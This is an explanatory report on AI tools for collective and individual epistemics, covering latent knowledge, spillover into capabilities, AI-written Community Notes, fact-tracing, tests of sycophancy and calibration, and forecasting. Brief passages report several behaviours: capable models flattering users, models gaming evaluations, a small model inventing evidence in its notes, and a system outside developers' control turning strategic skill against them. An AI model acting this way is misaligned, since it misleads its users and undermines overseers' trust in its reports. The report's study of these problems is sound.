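Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report what it has learned when nobody can directly reward it for honesty. The term comes from the Alignment Research Center, which mainly does theoretical work on the problem. Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful hypotheses about the economy, but its developers would see only its predicted prices. One approach is to look inside the model. In a mathematics experiment, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines whether a simple readout of a model's internal activity can pick up signs that an answer is correct when the model's stated confidence misses them. Researchers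 can test such a readout on questions with known answers, but they have to trust it on the rest.

Finnveden expects these methods to help understanding more than building because builders mostly have feedback already, such as whether code runs or a bridge stands. He thinks the methods would also help guard against AI persuasion, since people could be more sceptical of unsupported AI claims while still accepting those that came with a spot-checked argument. They would also improve the balance of control by letting developers use more of what their systems can do. He makes a similar case for training models directly on forecasting and strategy. Models have some grasp of these subjects after their initial training, so further training would partly add new ability and partly draw out hidden ability. He expects the amount of hidden ability to shrink overall, but isn't fully confident.

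However, building also has stretches without feedback, such as when choosing between two research directions that will each take years. AI companies would like their systems to do this kind of work, and a method for training AI on judgements that nobody can check would help them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) present this as an argument against working on scalable oversight: once AI outperforms the people who grade it, developers need better-than-human feedback to make further progress, so research on providing that feedback is capability research for a later stage. They list the argument under the heading "dubious", alongside arguments for the other side, because they think only measurement can settle such questions.

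### How much spillover is too much?

A simple calculation, for illustration only, shows what the worry depends on. Suppose that each unit of extra understanding has a value v, that each unit of extra building ability does harm h, and that every unit of understanding brings s units of building ability with it as spillover. The net value of a unit of work on understanding is then

v − s × h

which is positive only if s is below v/h. If the harm from a unit of building ability is four times the value of a unit of understanding, the limit is one quarter. With a spillover of one tenth, the work is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a spillover of one half, it is worth 1 − 2 = −1, and the world would be better off without it.

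If understanding and building were the same ability, s would be 1 and the work would help only if v exceeded h. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is good on balance would set h below zero and needn't worry about spillover. Both v and h should include only the work's counterfactual impact.

In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its grants might speed up AI by producing useful training data and by giving developers new benchmarks to compete on. It still thought the net effect was more likely to be good, because the sums were modest and the work concerned downstream tasks, such as extracting, structuring and expressing knowledge, rather than fundamental improvements to models. It had also designed the call to avoid rewarding deceptive abilities or agentic ones (those for acting independently). It added that the tools seemed well suited to making models more transparent,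 better calibrated and more truthful. It did not publish an estimate of the benefit or the harm.

Concentrating on downstream tasks should lower s, and keeping away from agentic and deceptive abilities should lower h. Spending modestly limits both the total harm and the total benefit, so it can't turn a harmful programme into a helpful one. In the case of benchmarks, it doesn't even limit the harm. The call hoped that published evaluations would start "a race to the top" among AI developers, and if they did, the developers would spend their own money and effort, which could be many times the size of the grant.

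In Forethought's appendices, Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob divide applications into those on the edge of AI progress and those that might feed back into it. They put automated negotiation on the edge. A better negotiating tool could bring transformative AI closer by adding to the excitement about AI and attracting investment, but it could also delay it a little by drawing talented people away from other AI work. They expect the net effect to be very small, so other consequences matter more. Automating research is different, because success in one field may help to automate others. For applications like this, they propose comparing the benefit of having the application early with how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole arrived slightly later. They think some applications will be worth the speed-up, however much someone dislikes faster AI progress. They also expect the world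 to lose more by forgoing useful applications as AI does more of the work that matters.

They don't sort the epistemic tools into these two groups. A tool that traces a quotation to its source seems as peripheral as the negotiator. But a system that weighs scientific evidence well enough to advise the official could also advise a laboratory on what to try next, so it belongs with automated research.

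The appendices also distinguish applications from paradigms, the underlying ways of building AI. One paradigm surrounds a language model with ordinary software that breaks a job into steps and passes text between them, so that people can read the intermediate stages. Another trains a single system end to end on whether it completes the whole job. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob consider the first more transparent and worry that the second may instil unintended goals. Promoting a safer paradigm could have lasting effects, because developers build later systems on earlier foundations. But it could also speed up AI overall more than promoting an application would, and rich companies may decide which paradigm wins anyway.

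They admit that the boundary is blurred, because one generation's application can become the next generation's foundation. Epistemic work could easily cross it. A fact-checker is an application, but a method for training models to state honest probabilities could become part of how every company trains its models. That would spread the benefit very widely, along with any spillover into general capabilities.

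### Is good reasoning just general capability?

Sceptics can argue that there is no real distinction between epistemic abilities and general capability. Reasoning carefully, judging how sure to be and thinking several steps ahead are useful for almost everything, so they may be what people mean by general capability.

Ren and colleagues tested part of this question in 2024. They ran 26 chat models through a dozen general tests, such as maths problems and medical questions, and used the results to give each model a single score for general capability. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their ranking by general capability. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the maths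 sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 0.815.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (researchers use it to study scalable oversight) | 0.888 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science (also a test bed for scalable oversight) | 0.777 |
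| Brier score | Quality of stated probabilities | 0.955, with accuracy on the same questions |
| Calibration error | Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.201, with accuracy on the same questions |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.668 |

The rows on probabilities show that results depend heavily on the choice of measure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a system gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It reflects both how far confidence differs from actual accuracy and how much uncertainty remains. A model that assigns 60% probability to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that assigns 99% and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a much better score of (0.99 − 0.90)² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.098. A model can therefore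 rank higher on Brier score just by knowing more. Calibration error doesn't measure knowledge, and it was only loosely related to accuracy.

Ren and colleagues concluded that properties closely tied to capability will probably improve anyway as models grow, and that safety researchers should work on problems that growth won't solve. By that standard, TruthfulQA scores were a poor target in 2024 and calibration was a better one. Reducing sycophancy was better still, because more capable models were more sycophantic. The paper also found that more capable models score higher on GPQA, which researchers use to test scalable oversight methods. That doesn't matter for this use, because the tests measure whether people with AI help can judge a stronger system's answers.

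Their models, which included Llama-3 70B and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, are now old, and they differ widely in ability, which tends to make correlations look stronger. A later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked the models so similarly that the results could not separate the two abilities, both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. A developer who claimed to have improved reasoning but not general ability would have trouble proving it with such tests. Some categories were clearly distinct, such as refusing dangerous requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. But the scoring method was a better predictor than the subject of which benchmarks agreed. Desai and colleagues point out that they didn't remove the effect of overall ability,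 which may drive scores on all the benchmarks. None of their eleven categories was calibration, forecasting or strategy.

A model's behaviour seems less closely tied to its ability than its knowledge is. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measured how readily models take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a popular ranking of general quality. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misaligned behaviour depended heavily on the models chosen. It was −0.45 among the first 21 models, 0.07 among 19 newer ones and −0.16 for all 40, though the true value for all 40 could be around −0.44. These results support treating control as separate from ability, but they provide little evidence about forecasting or strategic skill, which are abilities.

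Canale measured how the computing power needed to correct a fault grows with a model's size. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computing power needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. For sycophancy, it was estimated to grow almost in proportion to size, but the data were too uncertain to establish a trend. This fits the 2024 pattern, in which growth improved truthfulness more easily than it reduced sycophancy. The support is weak because the study is a preprint by one author, it used questions with only two possible answers, and the truthfulness result weakened considerably when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

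### What happens when researchers train for it

To estimate how much training a model for an epistemic ability spills over into its other abilities, researchers have to do the training and see what else improves. Correlations between models' scores don't measure this spillover. Larger models are better at both chess puzzles and medical questions, yet training a model on chess puzzles may not improve its answers to medical questions.

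*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 forecasting questions that AI had written from news articles. The model was rewarded for both correct answers and well-judged confidence. Its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting, covering obscure facts, graduate-level science and a broad range of academic subjects. This spillover is welcome, since better calibration makes any system easier to trust. The researchers didn't test whether the model had become better at writing software, which would have been closer to measuring s. They hope that training on a larger scale will bring wider gains in reasoning about uncertainty and seeking information, which they describe as old challenges in the quest for general intelligence. A supporter of differential development might take this as a warning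 that training for forecasting could also advance AI in general.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce calibration by itself. When the same researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model's stated confidence became so misleading that it would have scored better by stating none. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* explains that a reward for being right or wrong doesn't distinguish a confident mistake from a cautious guess. Accuracy can therefore rise while calibration gets worse. Many developers train reasoning models this way, so work on calibration may add something that general progress would leave out.

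A well-calibrated system may still have very little knowledge. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) trained models to judge scientific hypotheses, using a score that rewards honest probabilities. The models' confidence came to match their accuracy much better, and they also became better at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. In a scientific field they hadn't been trained on, the sensible level of confidence carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. Such a system is useful to the official because its confidence is low when it lacks the answer. To tell her which threats are real, it would need knowledge of the subject, which general training provides.

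*Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to write mathematics questions also made it better at solving them. The researchers trained the model to write questions of a chosen difficulty, meaning that exactly one of two other models they had picked could solve them. The model received no new mathematical material and no reward for solving problems, but it improved on problems from difficult competitions. Pratt and colleagues argue that setting a question at the right level takes all the skills needed to answer it, and more. Finnveden favours writing forecasting questions in bulk, among other projects. Those questions needn't hit a precise difficulty, so the spillover into general ability may be smaller, but the *Ask-E* result shows that spillover can come from work that looks like mere preparation.

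In the illustrative condition, s is probably low for calibration, resistance to flattery and correcting political bias, because a system can improve at these without learning to build anything. It is probably much higher for strategic judgement and accurate forecasting on unfamiliar subjects, which depend on broad knowledge and reasoning. If s is close to 1 for these skills, the work is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a unit of understanding does more good than a unit of building ability does harm. A system outside its developers' control could also use strategic skill against them. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty about s by training two copies of a model, one on forecasting and strategy and the other on unrelated material, with the same amount of computing power for each, and comparing how well they program and do AI research. The experiment would probably be cheap with a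 model of 8 billion parameters.

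## Which tools for checking claims and making decisions are proposed, and how would they work?

Much of what Forethought and Coefficient Giving have asked people to automate is work like checking a post or tracing a quotation, and automating it probably adds little to AI's general abilities. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools for "collective epistemics", which help many people at once work out what to trust. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes five tools that help one person make a decision, but Forethought calls this piece a rough research note and is less confident in it. For sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving named a few tools and a longer set of tests for AI models, and said it wouldn't be surprised if some of the best projects were not on its list.

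| Job | Forethought | Coefficient Giving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct a misleading claim where people read it | Community notes for everything | Fact-checkers, and Community Notes applied to other fields |
| Show where a claim came from | Provenance tracing | Fact-tracers |
| Find faults in an argument | Rhetoric highlighting | Argument analysers |
| Test AI systems | Evaluations of epistemic virtue | Tests of truthfulness, calibration, consistency and sycophancy |
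| Deal with a disagreement | Cheap arbitration | Arbitrators |
| Rate public figures on their record | Reliability tracking | No counterpart |
| Help one person decide | Recommenders, tutors, briefings, coaches, warnings | No counterpart |

The lists agree closely on the first four jobs, but their proposals for handling disagreements have little in common beyond a shared term. Coefficient Giving's arbitrator would help the two sides of an argument communicate, for example by reading a debate and suggesting bets that the participants could make on their views. Forethought's would act as a quick, neutral judge and settle disputes. Finnveden and Turan, among others, advised on both lists.

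### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes, which has been running on X since 2021, gives the best evidence on how such tools work in practice. A contributor proposes a short note, with sources, on a post that seems misleading. Other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

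The team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*, started with 500 contributors and a simple rule: a note was valid if 84% of its raters found it helpful. A large group with one political outlook can win a vote like that on its own. The team replaced the rule with a "bridging" algorithm, which uses matrix factorisation, a way of explaining a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. In simplified form:

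predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The computer finds the numbers that best fit everybody's ratings. It works out people's viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without anyone labeling them as left or right. X then shows notes with a high enough helpfulness score.

Suppose that 100 raters on one side call a note helpful and 10 on the other side call it unhelpful. The note has 91% approval, enough to pass under the old rule. Suppose also that helpful counts as 1 and unhelpful as 0, the first side has a viewpoint of −1 and the second +1, the average rating is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. A slant of −0.5 then predicts every rating exactly, with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first side and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. Because slant accounts for all the ratings, the note's helpfulness score is zero. If nine-tenths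 of each side had called the note helpful, the slant would be zero and the score would be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, which affects notes with few ratings most.

Baxter and colleagues say that people who usually disagree tend to agree only on notes that are also accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside study that supports this on one subject. The study found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But the algorithm can also hide accurate notes. If a mayor's supporters and opponents split over a correct note on burglary figures, voters never see it. Coleman defends this, arguing that a correct note that readers think is unfair won't inform them and may make them trust the system less.

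Forethought would extend the idea to anything people read online. An AI system would write each note and link it to a longer report with sources. A second system would predict whether a large majority of that page's readers would find the note helpful. If so, the browser would display the note next to the claim. Readers' actual reactions would be used to check the predictions. Forethought suggests starting with better bots for X and partnerships with other platforms. It thinks the hard part will be getting people to adopt the tool and to trust good versions of it over distorted ones.

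*Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the system at Meta, YouTube and TikTok, all of which the companies say are based on X's algorithm. Outsiders can study the effect of AI-written notes on X but not on the other platforms, because only X publishes its code and data.

### What happened when AI began writing notes

X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025. A new writer must pass checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a model trained on past ratings must predict that readers will like enough of them. X then sets the writer's daily limit by its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X shows minus the number that raters reject, divided by its total number of notes. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit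 500. X labels the notes as AI-written, and only people rate them.

X's own entrant, the Community Writer, produces most of the AI notes. One model picks posts likely to earn a note. Two versions of Grok, the language model made by X's sister company, then research each post and write drafts. Several filters throw out drafts that seem unhelpful, repeat a recent mistake, or cite a source that doesn't match the picture in the post. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

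Miller and colleagues found that in four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of the ratings. These are a company's figures about its own product, though anyone can check them against the public data. X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Some of that growth may have other causes, such as a feature X introduced in February 2026 in which Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no proposal from a human writer, but some of those would probably have got one if the AI hadn't been first.

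Studies disagree about whether AI notes do better than human ones.

| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R Street Institute: all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker: notes on the same set of posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: counting only people who rated every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |
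| Indicator: the AI writer and the human writer with the most accepted notes, late 2025 | 15% | 24% |

The first row comes from *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), in which Spence Purnell of the think tank R Street Institute analysed 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts. Purnell also looked only at notes that collected enough ratings for a verdict, and raters accepted 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. Together with the first row, these figures imply that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes reached a verdict, so this comparison leaves out most notes.

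In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison of AI and human notes. They built an AI note writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran it on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, but the human notes had a head start because X lets bots see a post only after enough users have flagged it. Where a post had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human ones came first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings against 22 for AI notes. To remove this head start, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18), although the difference in the share that X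 would have shown could be due to chance.

The human notes in Li and Bakker's sample did about twice as well as those in Purnell's, probably because users had already flagged all the posts in Li and Bakker's sample, while human contributors can write about anything they like. If so, a good part of the AI lead in the R Street figures comes from which posts the bots write about, and less from how well they write.

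The most direct evidence comes from people who rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. They gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time, which is a real but small advantage for AI notes. The advantage also depends on the bot, since Columbia Journalism Review found that the quality of AI notes varied greatly with how developers had designed their bots. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* reported an early count in which the busiest bot had more notes accepted than any person, 174 against 105, but only because it wrote many more.

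Raters could also say what they liked or disliked. In Li and Bakker's matched comparison, they praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58% against 51%) and called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%). But 37% of critical ratings called the AI note unnecessary, against 26% for human notes, often because the bot had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI notes had their largest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and little or none on AI-generated pictures. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested that people would remain better at writing notes on breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how readers interpret them.

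### Acceptance, accuracy and speed

Raters' approval does not prove that a note is accurate. When people criticised a note in Li and Bakker's study, they called it incorrect about as often when AI had written it (24.0%) as when a person had (22.6%), and the difference could be chance. That suggests AI notes are no less accurate than human ones, but raters may make the same mistake as the note, and nobody in the study checked the notes against an independent answer.

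A weak model can write Community Notes that look right but aren't. In *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*, Mahadevan trained a model with 7 billion parameters on helpful notes. It learned to correct a claim directly and end with a link, but not to base the correction on evidence. Its notes averaged 0.82 for factual quality over 331 attempts, while a much larger model with a full research process averaged 3.50, though over only six attempts. Giving the small model evidence hardly helped, because it copied some and made up the rest.

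Even a strong model can't find evidence that doesn't exist yet. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* reports that a bot can easily check when polling stations close, but that a rumour about a video of an election worker is much harder to check because the bot has to establish where and when the scene took place and what happened. It also reports that an accurate, neutrally worded note may still fail to persuade the raters.

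For notes that do appear, Miller and colleagues cite one estimate that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Both estimates cover notes in general, not AI-written ones. The main limit is timing, because notes often arrive after a post's most viral stage, according to a study of 237,180 noted posts and their reposts reported in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). A 46% cut in later reposts would lower a post's total by about 14% if 70% of its reposts came before the note, and by about 32% if 30% did.

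AI helps get notes written sooner. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But a note then has to wait for ratings. In the R Street Institute's data, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, which is not a statistically significant difference. Forethought's plan to publish notes based on predicted agreement would remove most of this delay. It would also remove the wait for ratings that has kept bad AI notes off X, so a note published on a wrong prediction would stay public until readers reacted.

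### Marking misleading sentences

While notes deal with flagrant cases, Forethought's rhetoric highlighter would check every sentence a person reads for smaller faults, such as loaded language, a selective quotation, or a citation that doesn't support the claim. It would split the text into claims, fetch the relevant passages from the works cited, and run classifiers trained on each type of fault. It would then estimate how much each fault matters and underline only those worth a reader's attention. In a writing mode, it would warn authors of faults before they publish.

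Forethought expects the first users to be peer reviewers, legislative staff, journalists and teachers, whose work depends on critical reading. One of its suggested first products is a button that checks whether a paper supports the statement citing it. That is probably the best place to start, because anyone can check the answer by reading the paper. Whether a phrase is "emotionally loaded" is much more a matter of opinion. Coefficient Giving's argument analysers avoid some of this difficulty by focusing on structure, such as whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

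False alarms could make the tool useless even if it is quite accurate. Suppose one sentence in 20 is misleading, and the tool catches 90% of misleading sentences but wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. A page of 20 sentences would then have on average 0.9 correct flags and 1.9 wrong ones, so about two flags in three would be mistakes. If the tool wrongly flagged only 1% of honest sentences, the page would average 0.9 correct flags and 0.19 wrong ones, so most flags would be correct.

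Cost is the weak point that Forethought itself stresses. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than the average word. Forethought guesses that deciding whether a post needs a note and writing one takes about 1,000 tokens. For highlighting, it assumes five calls to a model per sentence at 1,000 tokens each, which it admits is probably too many:

20 sentences × 5 calls × 1,000 tokens = 100,000 tokens a page

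100,000 tokens × 30 pages an hour = 3 million tokens an hour

Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the table uses round prices rather than any one company's.

| Price per million tokens | One note | One highlighted page | One hour's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $0.001 | $0.10 | $3 |
| $5 | $0.005 | $0.50 | $15 |
| $25 | $0.025 | $2.50 | $75 |
| $100 | $0.10 | $10 | $300 |

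Forethought's estimate of 1 to 10 cents a note corresponds to prices between $10 and $100. Mahadevan's bot cost about 5 cents a note using Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which is within Forethought's estimate. A small model cost him a fifth of a cent a note, but its notes contained factual errors.

At $25 per million tokens, highlighting everything one person reads would cost $75 an hour, which is more than readers would pay. But a news page needs highlighting only once, for $2.50, which is a fortieth of a cent for each of 10,000 readers. Using one 200-token call per sentence would cut the cost of an hour's reading from $75 to $3. The tool is therefore affordable for a newspaper's front page or a bill before parliament, but expensive for a private email that only one person will read.

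Most drafts are never shown, so each visible note costs more than one draft. In the largest of the four streams of posts that X supplies to bots, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in June 2026, and X eventually showed notes on 946 of them, or one in 81. At 5 cents a draft, that is about $4 for each visible note, before counting the filters and extra drafts. Volunteers' time is the larger constraint, and a system covering the whole web would run out of raters long before it ran out of money for tokens. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed, and 908 for every human one. If a rating takes half a minute, each visible AI note uses about two and a half hours of people's time.

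### Track records and sources

Forethought's reliability tracker would rate people instead of individual statements. It would collect a public figure's past statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI system would check whether the factual claims matched primary sources, the predictions came true, and the promises were kept on time. Readers would get a score for each type of statement and could see how the tool reached it. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how thorough the assessment is.

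It suggests starting with audiences who have a strong reason to care. Investment firms could buy assessments of company statements, an organisation could find out whose internal predictions deserve attention, and people who closely follow technology commentators could see them ranked in a league table. Scientists could use a version that assesses how accurately a paper's abstract describes its results.

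The tool's weak point is how it scores people. A commentator who predicts only the obvious would get an excellent rating, so Forethought proposes also measuring how interesting people's claims are and whether they delete old ones. The tool would score vague statements by averaging over their plausible meanings, and on controversial questions it would let users choose which sources to trust. Letting users choose has a serious drawback, because two readers who trust different sources could see opposite ratings of the same minister. People with low ratings would also have a strong incentive to attack the tool or sue its makers.

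Sampling limits how precisely a tracker can compare people's accuracy. If 80 of 100 sampled claims prove true, the person's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, even if the AI system makes no errors. A sample of that size could distinguish a careful commentator from a reckless one, but not someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who is right 85% of the time. Narrowing the range to about two percentage points either way would take some 1,500 claims, more than many people have made on record about a single subject.

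With provenance tracing, the voter would click on the claim "burglaries have doubled", and the tool would lead her from the post to a campaign leaflet, then to a newspaper article, and finally to the police table and its note about the new counting method. To find this chain, the tool would break documents into single claims, tag each as new or borrowed and as fact or opinion, follow the citations, and guess at uncited links. It would then score each source and pass the scores along the chain, checking for sources that only cite each other. A public database would store the results so that each claim had to be traced only once.

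The fact-tracers Coefficient Giving proposes would find and report the first mention of a common belief, the founding paper of a line of research, or the primary source of a quotation. Its proposed fact-checkers would also judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The difference matters for trust, because two people who will never accept the same verdict may still agree about where a number came from.

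Forethought sees no definite technical obstacle but warns that errors build up along a chain. A tool that follows each link correctly 95% of the time would get all of a five-link chain right about 77% of the time, and a ten-link chain about 60%. The full system would also be hard to start, because it would be most useful once it covered a large share of what people read. Its first users would probably be developers who need a reliable store of claims for their own AI systems, or scientists who want to know which results in their field are solid.

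### Testing the AI systems

All these tools depend on the AI models that run them. Forethought proposes public tests of epistemic virtue, with league tables that journalists can follow, and Coefficient Giving wanted much the same. Most people would never look at the scores, but Forethought expects the tests to work mainly by giving developers a target to train towards and by warning the public if a company's model starts to manipulate its users.

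Many of the tests use a "flip", in which the tester asks the same question twice and changes one detail that shouldn't affect the answer. To test for sycophancy, the voter's question about burglaries could come once from someone who says she supports the mayor and once from someone who says she opposes him. To test for a model's bias towards its maker, the tester could swap the names of two companies in an otherwise identical complaint. If the answers change, the model is responding to a detail it should ignore. Flip tests don't require a known correct answer, so they work on the official's questions as well as the voter's. But a model that gives everyone the same wrong answer would pass, so flip tests have to be combined with tests of truthfulness.

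Coefficient Giving's list includes other tests that need little or no answer key. One checks whether the reasons a model gives are the ones behind its answers. For example, the tester asks why it recommended refusing a permit, changes the factor it gave as the reason, and sees whether the recommendation changes. Another checks whether a model breaks the rules of probability, for instance by rating an attack on the power grid by criminals as more likely than an attack by anyone. A third measures whether people know more after talking to the model than before, which is close to the quiz that Finnveden proposed. Forethought adds a "pedantic mode", in which a model has to avoid statements that a careful reader could take as false. The tester extracts every claim such a reader might attribute to the model and checks each one against sources.

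Ren and colleagues found stronger sycophancy in the more capable of the models they compared, which is one reason to have public tests. Coefficient Giving thinks market pressure makes sycophancy worse, since mild flattery often pleases customers. It expects companies to reduce hallucinations without outside help, because hallucinations embarrass them.

For political bias, Community Notes provides an unusual kind of evidence, because raters' viewpoints are part of the data. Li and Bakker told their system to look for sources from across the political spectrum. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Writing f for a rater's viewpoint, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right, their main model gives the AI notes an advantage of

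0.104 − 0.087 × f − 0.190 × f²

This falls to zero at about f = 0.55 on the right and about −1.0 on the left. Beyond 0.55, the model predicts that raters prefer the human notes.

Li and Bakker describe the result as acceptance across the spectrum, which is fair for the average rater on each side. The pattern could mean that the AI notes lean slightly left. But right-leaning raters may instead distrust outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, which the AI notes cited much more often than human notes did, or they may like AI-written notes less, since X labels them. Ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A flip test could help by giving the bot pairs of equally false posts that favour opposite parties and checking whether it corrects both equally firmly.

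Developers may also train their models to pass the tests without the models gaining the virtues. Forethought suggests changing the testing methods from time to time so that training for a high score stays close to training for the virtues themselves. It also argues that an imperfect test is better than none, because developers already train their models to do well on tests of other things.

### Help with one person's decisions

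The tools in Forethought's second sketch are for people who have access to the facts but lack the time, attention or calm to use them well.

A recommender would choose content that a person will be glad to have read a few days later, instead of content that keeps her scrolling. Forethought thinks the main difficulties are that platforms earn money from advertising and may block such a tool, and that data on what people value in hindsight is hard to collect. A personal tutor would work out what she needs to learn, build a course around the gaps in her knowledge, and fit the lessons into her day. Every part of the tutor looks possible, but making it reliable would take a lot of engineering.

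Deep briefing is the tool most relevant to the official. She would describe her decision to an AI system, which would ask what matters to her, read the relevant documents and emails, and look for precedents. It would map who has a stake in the outcome, test the options for weaknesses, and return a short brief that she could expand for more detail. Forethought expects two problems. Much of what she knows about the situation isn't written down, and models give good standard advice on standard problems but do worse when the details matter. A decision about a new kind of AI system is very far from standard. Forethought suggests developing the tool on purchases such as second-hand cars, where many people face similar choices, but success there would be weak evidence of how well the tool would work on her decision.

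A reflection coach would mostly listen, ask questions, and push back when something seemed wrong, to help people separate what they want from what they think they ought to want. The last tool, which Forethought calls a guardian angel, would watch a person's email and documents and interrupt when she was about to do something she might regret. An early version could hold back an angry email, or query an unusually expensive trade at an investment firm. People would switch the tool off unless it was right most of the time.

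Forethought isn't sure that any of these would beat an ordinary chatbot, which many people already use to talk through decisions. If they wouldn't, it thinks it would be better to persuade chatbot companies to add the features. It also says that the people who would gain most from a coach may be the least willing to use one, and singles out decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots could affect everybody else.

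## Why does forecasting come first, and how good are AI forecasters?

Forecasts are much easier to grade than a reflection coach, because nobody sees how a person would have decided without the coach. If on Monday a system gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by Friday, then on Friday everyone will know whether it passed, including people who disliked the forecast. Scorers don't need to share the forecaster's politics or understand its methods, and a long record of good scores gives outsiders a reason to trust the next forecast.

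Coefficient Giving, which favoured forecasting over other tools, was mainly interested in judgmental forecasting, in which the forecaster relies on judgement because no statistical model or trend gives the answer. Weather services and supply-chain planners have large sets of structured data, but nobody has such data on nuclear war or an untested technology. For questions like these, a forecaster has to choose which past events are comparable and decide how far the new case differs from them.

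These forecasts are usually graded by Brier score, where lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 70% likely. If she says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, if the true probability is p and she states q, her expected score is

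p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nobody can avoid the first term, which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability.

A single outcome reveals very little about who is the better forecaster. Suppose the official's forecaster gives a 12% chance of a serious cyberattack and the developer says 1%. If no attack happens, the developer scores 0.0001 and the forecaster 0.0144, so the developer looks better. Even if 12% is exactly right, this will happen 88% of the time, and the official would need around 140 similar, independent cases for the forecaster's expected lead to reach two standard errors. She will never have that many, so the forecaster's record has to come from more common events, and she has to hope that its skill carries over to her question.

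### Three horizons

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden says he cares most about the first forecasting systems to reason far better than unaided people during the years when transformative AI arrives. He expects them to move back and forth between kinds of evidence, including base rates (how often similar events have happened before), rather than follow a fixed series of steps. How developers could train them depends on how long it takes to learn the answers.

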